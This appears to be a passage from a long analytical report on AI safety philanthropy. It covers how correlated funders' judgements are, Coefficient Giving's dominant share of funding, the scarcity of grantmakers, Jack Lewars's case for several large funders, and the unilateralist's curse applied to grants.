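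Researchers have recently measured r for AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 questions, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 per cent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten other models had a lower correlation of 0.21 but were still worth only 3.5 independent judges.

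Models learn from much of the same text, so these correlations can't be applied directly to people who run foundations. But they show that AI judges from different developers can share many mistakes, and that a fairly low correlation is enough to make most of a panel redundant.

The same reasoning applies to the effective number of funders, which rose from 1.85 in 2025 to 3.03 in 2026. That number is 1 / H, where H is the sum of the squared funding shares. If any two funders' errors have correlation r, it becomes 1 / (H + r(1 − H)). At r = 0.5, it rises only from 1.3 to 1.5, so most of the apparent gain disappears if the new funders tend to make the same mistakes as Coefficient.

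The average opinion matters less to an applicant, because one funder's approval may be enough. Suppose each of ten funders has a one-in-five chance of recognising an unusual but excellent project. If they judge independently, all ten miss it about 11 per cent of the time. If they instead follow one shared opinion half the time and judge independently the other half, which also gives a correlation of 0.5, all ten miss it about 45 per cent of the time. A single funder would miss it 80 per cent of the time, so ten correlated funders are still better than one, and about as good as three or four independent ones. But the project is about four times as likely to go unfunded as it would be if all ten judged independently.

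### How someone could measure r for funders

Nobody seems to have measured r for AI safety funders. Kohli had a correct answer to compare against for every question, but grants have no such answers, and their effects may take a decade to appear.

Old proposals could show whether funders make the same errors. Staff at ten funders would score 200 of them without conferring, and a separate panel that knew how the projects turned out would score the results. Each funder's error on a proposal is the difference between its score and the panel's. Scoring 200 proposals would be enough to estimate a correlation of 0.5 between two funders' errors to within about 0.1. But only funded projects have results to score. And if the panel shares the funders' assumptions, it will make some of the same mistakes. Those mistakes would not show up as errors, so the estimated correlation would be too low.

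The other option is to compare opinions that already exist. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has each recommender's valuations but publishes only totals for each track. Lightcone Commons imports applications from Manifund, grantmaking.ai and the Long-Term Future Fund, so separate groups have probably judged some of the same proposals. Comparing their scores would overestimate r, because good judges also agree when they are both right. This would give an upper limit on r, while the test with old proposals would tend to give a lower one.

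Lists of completed grants, such as Manifund's database of more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders, are less useful because funders try not to pay for the same thing twice. Two funders who agree about everything might divide the good projects between them, leaving their lists with nothing in common.

### The same few advisers

The value of r is unknown, but a shared adviser would raise it most. If ten donors all accept Coefficient's recommendations, they all make Coefficient's errors, and r is close to 1. Donors who reject some recommendations lower r a little, but they can't correct a mistake about a project Coefficient never recommended.

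Coefficient advises more AI donors than it used to. It reported more than 20 in October 2025, and in May 2026 Muehlhauser wrote in its appeal for staff that it was advising dozens of other AI safety funders, some of whom could give billions. He also described the $1 billion planned for 2026 as Good Ventures' money, with the advised donors' grants on top. That suggests Moskovitz and Tuna provide close to 56 per cent of the field's money, the top of the range estimated earlier, and that Coefficient's staff guide an even larger share. If the advised donors add $200 million not counted elsewhere in Manifund's table, Coefficient's staff guide about 58 per cent of the total. In October Coefficient appointed a managing director, Joe Huston, to expand its advice to major philanthropists.

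Transformer named Longview, Astralis and the Effective Institutions Project as the other advisers likely to attract Anthropic employees who want to fund AI safety. Four advisers are much better than one if they reach their own conclusions. But if a thousand employees became donors and chose among these four, most projects would still get at most four opinions.

### Shared staff, money and friends

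The advisers and funds also hire from one another. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Julian Hazell (2026) described leaving Coefficient's AI policy team after two and a half years to work on grantmaking strategy at Astralis. Astralis, which had wanted to rely less on outside recommendations, thus got part of its in-house expertise from Coefficient, the largest outside recommender. Lowe Lundin went from Astralis to the Transformative AI Fund, where his adviser is Caleb Parikh, who used to lead the Long-Term Future Fund. Both evaluate applications for Lightcone Commons. Michael Belinsky went from Schmidt Sciences to the OpenAI Foundation. Schmidt's advisory board includes Zhang, of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the people Hazell says drew him to Open Philanthropy.

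Grantmakers who change jobs take along their contacts and their sense of what a good project looks like, which makes the two employers more alike. But moving can also let them act on judgements that their old employer blocked. Hazell wrote that grantmakers sometimes can't support work they think is good because their donors object to it. Someone who left Coefficient could use another donor's money to fund projects that Good Ventures had declined, which would change the funding decision even though the grantmaker's opinion stayed the same.

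Hazell says that grantmakers also talk to grantmakers elsewhere about current work, as a normal part of the job, so that they can advise each other on decisions. This may make their judgements less independent. *When is a crowd wise?* (2014) cites a 2011 experiment in which people's predictions became more alike after they saw one another's, which could make the group less accurate.

If one funder tells another that a laboratory's director is about to leave, both make better decisions, even though their opinions become more similar. But if a funder shares only that it rejected the laboratory, others may copy the decision without learning the reason. Each grantmaker can guard against this by writing down a score before asking what anyone else thinks.

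Financial ties have a similar effect. Coefficient funds BlueDot, whose seed grant programme offers new groups introductions to Coefficient and Longview for their next round of funding. The introductions help the groups, but they also give BlueDot a reason to prefer founders whom Coefficient and Longview would like. A tie between funders doesn't always influence their choices. Moskovitz provides nearly half the money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round, but the fund's recommenders still make their own valuations.

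The people in this small field also know one another socially, and some, like Karnofsky and Daniela Amodei, are married to each other. Transformer reported that nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. The Amodeis have distanced themselves from effective altruism. Transformer still warned of groupthink, because many of the nonprofits that monitor companies like Anthropic employ people who see AI much as Anthropic's staff do.

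Coefficient is Transformer's main funder, so this criticism of the field's narrowness comes from within the group it criticises. Thirty people at a conference are also weak evidence about a company with about 5,300 employees. But the donors who care most about AI safety are more likely than their colleagues to attend such events, and their choices are the ones that matter here.

### Too few people to judge the projects

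New donors could avoid the existing advisers by hiring their own staff, but few experienced people are available. Hazell estimated in March 2026 that 30 to 60 people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including programme leaders and advisers. He called this a quick, low-confidence estimate. It is consistent with Manifund's count of 140, which includes some support staff. Manifund's expected total for 2026 works out to $31 million to $62 million for each of Hazell's 30 to 60 people.

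Muehlhauser made the shortage his main argument for joining Coefficient. He wrote that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance, through grants and investments, within several years. He put a new grantmaker's total grants in the first year at over $30 million and thought they could plausibly pass $100 million. When Coefficient hires one person fewer, he said, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

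If "tens of billions" means $20 billion over five years, donors will want to spend $4 billion a year. At Muehlhauser's rates, that would take between 40 and 130 grantmakers. The field has perhaps 30 to 60, most of them already busy, so a donor who wants to start soon can realistically either give through an existing team or hire someone away from one. Anyone hired that way has been trained to judge projects as their old team does.

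Each new hire also makes the existing teams more attractive to donors. Hazell argued that more grantmakers would bring in more money, because donors give more readily when skilled people can find and check projects. He was describing the whole field, but donors will presumably prefer the advisers with the most staff, and Coefficient has more than half of the field's grantmakers by Manifund's count.

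The shortage can lead funders to make similar mistakes even if they never talk. At Coefficient, Hazell regularly saw plausibly good enough proposals get rejected or wait too long because nobody had time to assess them. If other funders are equally busy, they will all turn down an unfamiliar project that takes three weeks to understand. The applicant may conclude that five funders thought the idea was bad, when none of them had examined it properly.

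Some readers of Muehlhauser's appeal doubted that grantmakers are so scarce. The regrantor Marcus Abramovitch estimated that about 1,400 people work on AI safety and 50 are grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker. He thought one grantmaker could handle more than that. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the relevant comparison is with everyone who could work on AI safety if someone paid them, and that creating new projects takes much more time than renewing old grants. Abramovitch was unconvinced and answered that plenty of unspent money might mean grantmakers should do the work themselves.

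Coefficient's own standards explain part of the scarcity. Muehlhauser said that when its first choice declines, it sometimes hires the runner-up, but won't go below its standard, because managers' time is scarce too. According to a rejection email that one commenter posted, these jobs drew over 1,500 applications, and successful candidates had stood out for their earlier involvement with AI safety or similar fields and for being comfortable reasoning in terms of expected value, the average outcome weighted by probability. These are sensible qualities in a grantmaker, but choosing 10 people from 1,500 for them, and training those people together, will also produce a group who tend to notice and miss the same things.

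Muehlhauser said that generalist grantmakers can start straight out of university, and gave four examples from his own team. Another commenter claimed that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. But if Muehlhauser is right that beginners can do well, a new foundation doesn't need to hire Coefficient's former staff. It could train people from different backgrounds, though it would start more slowly and make some bad early grants.

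Coefficient's growing effort to recruit founders raises a similar concern. Muehlhauser wants them to start projects such as a trustworthy scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* objects that grantmakers look for these founders among people they already know, but Muehlhauser reported that much of Coefficient's success so far had come from people outside its immediate networks. Even founders from outside those networks would be working on problems Coefficient chose.

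### Scott Alexander's question

The Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to show that grantmaking doesn't require scarce experts. Scott Alexander, an occasional evaluator for the fund, raised this in a comment on Coefficient Giving's appeal in May. He wrote that the fund hires people for a month or two to direct millions of dollars, largely to groups that seem good and short of money. If that works, he argued, Coefficient should be able to do the same. But if grantmaking requires rare skill, the fund is probably doing harm, and he wanted to know so he could stop supporting it.

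Muehlhauser answered partly that the two funders do different work. As far as he knew, the fund makes almost all of its grants in response to applications, while most of the new staff time on his team would go into strategy and finding founders, which takes far longer than reviewing applications. Both funders could therefore be right about how many people they need.

His four explanations for the gaps Alexander noticed also involve less disagreement than the exchange suggests. Coefficient could think as highly of a group as Alexander does if the group is limiting its reliance on Coefficient, has new needs or is waiting for a review. Even when a grant falls below Coefficient's standard, two funders can agree on how much good it would do and decide differently because one has better uses for its money.

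Alexander's examples were Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and the Tarbell Center. Another commenter, Julia Wise, noted that Coefficient had funded almost all of them, most within the past year, though perhaps not at the level Alexander had in mind. So Alexander and Muehlhauser mostly disagreed about amounts and timing.

They may have disagreed more about other grants. Muehlhauser said he didn't know many of the groups in the fund's latest batch, and he guessed that many of those he did know had gaps for the reasons he had listed. But in some cases he had specific information that made him doubtful, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time and context would have chosen the same groups. He named no grants, so outsiders can't judge whether he or the evaluators were right.

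A commenter called Larks suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which explanation applied to each application. This would stop evaluators from paying for something Coefficient was about to fund, and warn them of problems they had missed. It would also show whether the two funders disagreed about what is worth funding or only had different facts, since in the second case the evaluators would change their minds after learning what Muehlhauser knew. The fund would need to collect its evaluators' scores before sharing this information, or some evaluators would follow Coefficient.

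### Where funders do disagree

Some disagreements between funders clearly come from more than missing information. Agent foundations, AI welfare and advocacy for a pause have received funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic or Longview when Coefficient gave little or nothing. Muehlhauser and the outgoing lead of the Long-Term Future Fund, both experienced grantmakers, disagree about whether hiring more grantmakers would help much.

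Funders also have aims too different for any single adviser to have recommended them all. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million, at least $5 million of it from Tallinn, for getting leading AI companies to inspect one another's security under independent supervision, according to Manifund. Schmidt Sciences puts more of its AI money into useful applications and faster progress than into safety. Tallinn, who wants speed limits for AI, is unlikely to share that aim. The Future of Life Institute pays people to make videos and other content about AI risk, and gives priority to criticism of the industry's "race-to-replace".

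Disagreements between funders are more direct evidence about their independence than a list of job moves, since shared staff and friendships show only how errors could spread. But people notice disagreements because they are unusual, so collected examples are weak evidence of how often funders agree. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, Lightcone Commons and Macroscopic also expect to give only about $209 million together in 2026, or 11 per cent of the field's total, and many of the groups they support have received money from Coefficient too.

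Funders' judgements are therefore probably more correlated for some kinds of research than for others. Most funders like interpretability and practical tests of AI systems, and they tend to know the same laboratories, so a tenth opinion on this work adds little. They agree much less about theory, AI welfare and slowing AI down, so even one more funder willing to consider such work could change what gets done.

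A new funder's background matters for the same reason. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 AI judges and found that errors had a correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.34 between models of different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another from a family already included. If two funders' errors have a correlation of 0.8, the two are worth 1.1 independent judges. Adding a third funder whose errors are just as correlated with theirs raises this to only 1.15, while adding one whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with theirs raises it to 1.7.

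## Are several large funders better than one larger funder?

In 2026 Jack Lewars asked future donors from the AI industry to compare a world where Coefficient Giving is twice as big with one where a second organisation of Coefficient's present size works beside it. Both worlds have the same amount of money and differ only in how many organisations decide where it goes. Lewars prefers two organisations, in AI safety and in Coefficient's other causes.

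Lewars declares a conflict of interest and tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He founded Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, increasingly from technology and AI, and he manages its small global health fund. If donors spread their money over more funds, more of them will want advice, and some may choose his fund.

### Lewars's reasons

His main reason is that grantees depend too heavily on Coefficient. One programme officer, judging under uncertainty, can in effect decide whether an organisation survives, and Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. He considers a field too concentrated if no other funder could become a grantee's majority funder. No other funder could do so for recipients of the largest AI safety grants, though others could probably replace a grant of a few million dollars. He also claims that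 Coefficient gives at least ten times as much as almost any other AI safety funder. By Manifund's estimates, that was true of every fund with a 2025 figure except Longview, and in 2026 it is true of all except Longview and the OpenAI Foundation.

Lewars also thinks people working in separate organisations catch one another's mistakes better than the same people in one office. He wants a second funder to take the other side of close calls, which he describes as 60:40. Suppose Coefficient's staff think each of ten projects has a 40 per cent chance of deserving a grant. They will decline all ten, although about four deserve the money. A second team could fund some of those four, provided it doesn't share the first team's assumptions.

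He also worries about relying on one organisation's reputation and assets, and recalls that FTX's collapse did a lot of damage even though FTX supplied only a small part of the funding. A second funder with AI shares would protect grantees from a scandal at Coefficient, but it might run short of money if those shares crashed.

The next reason is that large and small grants need different timetables, checks and tolerance for risk. Lewars doubts that one organisation can make both $100 million and $100,000 grants well. His evidence comes from global health, where small charities have reported long waits for GiveWell to assess them. In AI safety the evidence is mixed. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months, in grants ranging from quick payments for the use of AI models to seed money for new organisations. A large funder can also pay someone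 else to make the small grants. FAR.AI runs a programme for academics and independent researchers with $12 million from Open Philanthropy, but considers only people nominated by established experts, because it has too few staff to evaluate more. Small applicants therefore need more grantmakers, but those grantmakers could all spend the same donor's money.

Finally, Lewars compares Coefficient to a monopsonist, the only buyer in a market. Coefficient has encouraged its best grantees to plan for higher salaries and bigger budgets, whereas a textbook monopsonist pays too little. The comparison works better for what work gets produced, because researchers and smaller funders tend to follow the biggest buyer's view of which problems and groups deserve attention.

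### How diverse FAR.AI's and Epoch's funding is

If Lewars is right about dependence, a grantee with several funders should be freer to change its research agenda than a grantee with one. Nobody seems to have compared how often the two kinds of grantee change their agendas, but a few grantees have published enough about their income to show what "several funders" means in practice.

In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, the laboratory said that its 2025 supporters were a diverse group and that diverse funding would help it keep its research independent, offer long-term jobs and survive changes in funders' priorities. It planned to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 and start a team working on technical questions in AI governance.

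Grant records suggest that nearly all of FAR.AI's money came from Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *FAR.AI — AI Field Building (2025)* records $6.65 million in April 2025, given on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. Longterm Wiki, a site that compiles grant records, lists another $29 million in September 2025, with a title in Open Philanthropy's style. If Open Philanthropy recommended both, it accounted for $35.65 million that year. Even if the four other funders that FAR.AI named gave $5 million between them, Open Philanthropy's share would be 88 per cent.

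Epoch AI's *Funders* names eight donors besides Coefficient that have each given at least $70,000. Coefficient has given $47.8 million since June 2022, and the other gifts with a stated amount come to $2.2 million, so Coefficient supplied 96 per cent of the total. Its share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because Epoch also earns undisclosed sums from contracts with governments and companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

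These two prominent grantees are not a representative sample, but for both, the number of listed funders is a very poor guide to what would happen if the largest donor left.

### General support and money for a project

According to Epoch's list, about 93 per cent of Coefficient's $47.8 million is general support, which Epoch can spend as it sees fit. The rest is for specific purposes, such as a computing budget and a public tracker of data centres. About a fifth of the other donors' money is for named projects, such as research on robotics or a pilot for a new benchmark. So Epoch's dominant funder gives it more day-to-day freedom than its minor funders do.

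FAR.AI has received both unrestricted and restricted grants. Open Philanthropy gave it $625,000 for general support in 2022. The $6.65 million grant of April 2025 is for events, outreach and the staff who run them, over two years, so FAR.AI couldn't move that money to research on deceptive models without permission. The title of the $29 million grant mentions both research and field-building, which cover most of what FAR.AI does, so FAR.AI can probably decide for itself how to spend much of that money.

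Suppose two laboratories each have $10 million for two years. The first got all of it from a single funder as general support. The second got $2 million from each of five funders, and each grant pays for a different project. Halfway through, both conclude that their main project is a dead end. The first can switch to another project the next day. The second has to ask the funder of that project, and also has to ask any of the other four funders whose money it wants to move.

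At renewal, the advantage shifts to the laboratory with five funders. If a single funder dislikes the new direction, its laboratory loses all its funding, while the laboratory with five funders loses $2 million if one of them objects. Staff at the single-funder laboratory who foresee this may never change direction. A laboratory is freest with general support from several funders whose grants end at different times. Project grants from new donors protect its budget but not its freedom to change direction.

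Lewars thinks protection from a $100 million donor depends partly on leaders strong enough to reject the donor's advice, and partly on other donors giving as much, which reduces that donor's influence. The leaders' strength matters more while funding is as concentrated as it is in AI safety.

### When a grantee limits one funder's share

Some grantees protect their independence by capping how much they take from any one funder, which creates what Coefficient Giving calls an implicit match. If a grantee won't let one funder supply more than a share *c* of its income, each dollar from elsewhere allows it to accept *c* / (1 − *c*) dollars from that funder. A stricter cap therefore gives new donors a smaller match. Each dollar they give is matched by a dollar if the cap is one half, 50 cents if it is one third, and 25 cents if it is one fifth.

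The match also lets a grantee grow without becoming less dependent on Coefficient. Suppose a group limits Coefficient to half of its funding and has reached that limit. If a new donor gives it $1 million, it can take another $1 million from Coefficient, which then still supplies half. If the new donor later leaves, the group must either give up Coefficient's extra million too, losing $2 million in total, or break its own rule.

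Epoch clearly doesn't apply such a cap to its gifts. Under a cap of one half, it could have accepted only $2.2 million of Coefficient's $47.8 million, to match the $2.2 million it received from other donors. It would be about a tenth of its present size, not counting contracts. Few research groups would choose that, and few other donors could have filled the gap.

Having many small donors can help a group look independent of major funders and industry, which could matter if it lobbies or gives evidence to lawmakers. Longview Philanthropy considered this benefit when assessing projects for its public fund, before it decided to close the fund. But the fund's grants were too small to change who provided most of a large group's funding.

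### The unilateralist's curse

When funders act independently, one of them can pay for something that all the others think is dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier who brought wild rabbits to Australia in 1859, which many others could have done but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

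Their model has *N* people, each able to carry out a project alone. Each wants to act only if the project's true value, *V*, is positive, but sees only an estimate, which is *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one person mistakes a harmful project for a good one is

*p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*)

and the chance that at least one of the *N* people does so is

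*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a project's true value is −1 and each person's estimate of it has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, one person acting alone would go ahead 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one person goes ahead is about 50 per cent with four people and 58 per cent with five. Nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action. The average of their estimates is about right, but the highest estimate decides, and it tends to be too high.

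The same calculation applies to grants, and additional funders improve the odds for good projects as much as for harmful ones. If five funders decide independently and each has a 10 per cent chance of backing a project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single funder.

| Number of funders | Each would back it with probability 0.1 | Each would back it with probability 0.01 |
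|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 2 | 19% | 2% |
| 5 | 41% | 5% |
| 15 | 79% | 14% |
| 100 | Over 99% | 63% |

Lewars takes this objection seriously but replies that the money would support fewer than 15 organisations of Coefficient's rank, and that a few careful funders are much safer than hundreds. That is true of projects nearly everyone would reject, as the right-hand column shows. His reply is much less reassuring about projects that one funder in ten would support, because about four in five of them would find a backer among 15 funders.

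Moving from one funder to five raises the chance of a grant by 31 percentage points, both for neglected good projects and for harmful ones. More funders are therefore better only if the projects that most funders reject do more good than harm overall. If a harmful project does three times as much harm as a neglected one does good, more than three-quarters of those rejected projects must be good.

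In the model, only rarely would a good project appeal to just one funder in ten. If funders are as likely to overrate a project as to underrate it, each recognises a good project more than half the time, and all five would miss it at most 3 per cent of the time. A good project with so little support must be facing a shared prejudice, or a standard so high that merely good work fails. If the funders share a prejudice, their decisions aren't independent. When they follow one common opinion half the time, the chance that at least one of the five makes a grant falls from 41 to 25 per cent, for neglected and harmful projects alike.

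Funders may also disagree about which projects are harmful. Epoch says that many of its projects may help to advance AI, and that its staff are split on whether such advances will be good for the world. It worked with OpenAI on a leading mathematics benchmark. Someone who wants AI development to pause could reasonably call that work harmful, while Coefficient considers Epoch one of its best grantees. A new funder who backs work that Coefficient won't fund could be correcting a blind spot or causing harm, and the people involved may never agree which.

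Extra funders pose less risk when they pay for training or data than when they pay for work whose results could be dangerous in the wrong hands, because harm is smaller if someone can undo it. A funder can stop paying a laboratory after a year, but nobody can take back a published method for getting round a model's safeguards.

### Would one funder be safer?

Bostrom and colleagues consider letting one arbitrary member of the group decide, such as the tallest, so Lewars is wrong that none of the paper's remedies involves giving power to a single decision-maker. In their model, this "tallest-decides" norm does nearly as well as a much more complicated method. In *Unilateralist*, an email to a discussion list, Sandberg also suggested picking one person at random when better methods are impractical. A dominant funder would lift the curse in this model, since a harmful project that each funder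 would back with probability 0.1 would go ahead 10 per cent of the time instead of 41.

"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" doesn't recommend letting the tallest person decide, because nothing protects the group from that person's mistakes. A majority vote does better in the paper's model. If five funders voted and a project needed three votes, a project that each funder would back with probability 0.1 would be funded about 0.9 per cent of the time. But a neglected research agenda with the same level of support would also be funded less than a tenth as often as it would be with one funder.

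Funders can also raise their own standards without talking to anyone. Each can assume it is the most optimistic of the group and ask whether it would still fund the project. If good and bad projects are equally common, and estimation errors are as large as the real differences between projects, the best threshold rises from an estimated value of 0 to 0.54 with two funders and 1 with four. A funder can also learn from nobody else having acted. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* explores this idea. In AI safety, this is weak evidence, because grantmakers are so busy that the others may never have read the proposal.

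The paper's authors admit that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, a concession that *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes up. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably wouldn't have. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse can do good where other pressures already discourage people from acting alone. Independent AI safety funding probably has some of those pressures, since one grantmaker's standards influence so many others. That supports having a few more funders who act alone, but not a hundred.

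A dominant funder can also make bad grants. In 2022, Effective Ventures bought Wytham Abbey, a historic house, for £14.9 million with funding from Open Philanthropy. It planned to use the house for events, but sold it for £6 million in 2025. Lewars thought the building unsuitable and objected that the person who assessed the grant sat on the recipient's board. He accepts that a bad outcome doesn't prove that the grant was a bad decision. A second large funder couldn't have stopped the purchase, because Open Philanthropy could pay for it alone. Open Philanthropy could also have dealt with the conflict of interest without a second funder, by asking a different colleague to assess the grant.

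The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse, when any one member of a group can block a project. Capping each funder's share of a laboratory's income can create this problem. A laboratory that takes no more than a fifth of its income from any one funder needs at least five. If it has only five to ask, and each is independently 90 per cent likely to agree, the chance that all five agree is only 59 per cent.

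### Duplicate grants, scarce staff and lost economies of scale

Two funders working separately may pay for the same thing. Longview and Coefficient were both recommending Forethought to their donors. If each group had covered its baseline budget, Forethought would have received $4.8 million, $0.9 million more than it wanted even to expand. Funders can prevent this by calling each other, or by giving through a platform that divides the cost, such as Lightcone Commons. Lewars still considers the time spent coordinating a drawback for both funders.

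New organisations would also compete for experienced grantmakers, who are already scarce. Lewars expects a talent war and suggests recruiting outside the usual circles, for instance among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. That is a good solution for global health. Many of them could manage AI safety grants too, but most would have to learn the technical knowledge needed to judge a research proposal on interpretability.

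He concedes that inexperienced teams would make worse grants at first, and presents this as a tradeoff between the short and long term. The tradeoff looks worse to people who expect AI to transform society within a few years, because a new team's bad early years would fall when grants matter most. This is probably why he advises most donors to help existing mid-sized funds grow instead of starting new ones, since a fund that already gives tens of millions of dollars has already made some of its mistakes.

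A single large organisation should in theory cost less to run than two, but staff numbers in AI safety show little sign of this. By Manifund's estimates, Coefficient will give about $13.3 million per staff member in 2026, and the other 12 funders about $13.1 million. These estimates are too rough to rule out a small saving, and they don't measure the quality of the grants.

Lewars adds that existing organisations couldn't spend all the new money. He doubts that a large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, which would limit Coefficient and GiveWell to about $2.8 billion between them. Coefficient already plans to grow its AI spending faster than that, roughly tripling it in 2026. If it sustains that growth by making larger grants, more money will reach researchers, but fewer people will decide on each dollar.

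Lewars's best-known example is Warren Buffett, who in 2006 pledged most of his giving to the Gates Foundation and avoided the cost of building his own. Lewars thinks a separate Buffett foundation would have added a second set of judgements, while Bill Gates could have paid for his foundation's grants himself. This argument assumes Buffett's foundation would have been nearly as good as the Gates Foundation, which people who favour one large funder doubt.

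### Does comparing notes bring back a single judgement?

Lewars's last answer to the unilateralist's curse is that a handful of funders who share information would hardly be acting alone. But this coordination weakens his case for having several funders. If five funders discuss every proposal until they agree, an applicant they reject has no other large funder to apply to, just as when Coefficient was the only one.

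Sharing information needn't go that far. One of the paper's remedies is to "comply in action, defy in thought", which means deferring to a group's decision while keeping your own opinion. Funders who want to protect neglected agendas need nearly the reverse, because they can learn facts from one another and still make their own decisions. Manifund's bulletin already reports each fund's budget and plans without ranking applicants. Funders could also tell one another which grants they are about to make, which would prevent duplicates without revealing anything about the proposals they turned down.

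Warnings about harm are worth sharing too. Suppose a funder who wants to back a harmful project asks the other four first, and their warnings change its mind half the time. The chance that the project goes ahead falls from 41 to about 20 per cent. If the funder ignores the others when they merely think a project useless, a neglected agenda still has a 41 per cent chance of being funded.

This depends on funders telling the two kinds of objection apart. Some would call a campaign for a pause harmful because it might inflame public debate, and others would say the same of Epoch's benchmarks because they might speed up AI. If such objections count as warnings, the group can talk each member out of almost any unusual grant. Funders could limit warnings to specific dangers that someone else can check, such as a plan to publish instructions for making a pathogen, and leave disagreements about strategy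 to each funder. Even then, describing a danger to others can spread it, as the paper notes.
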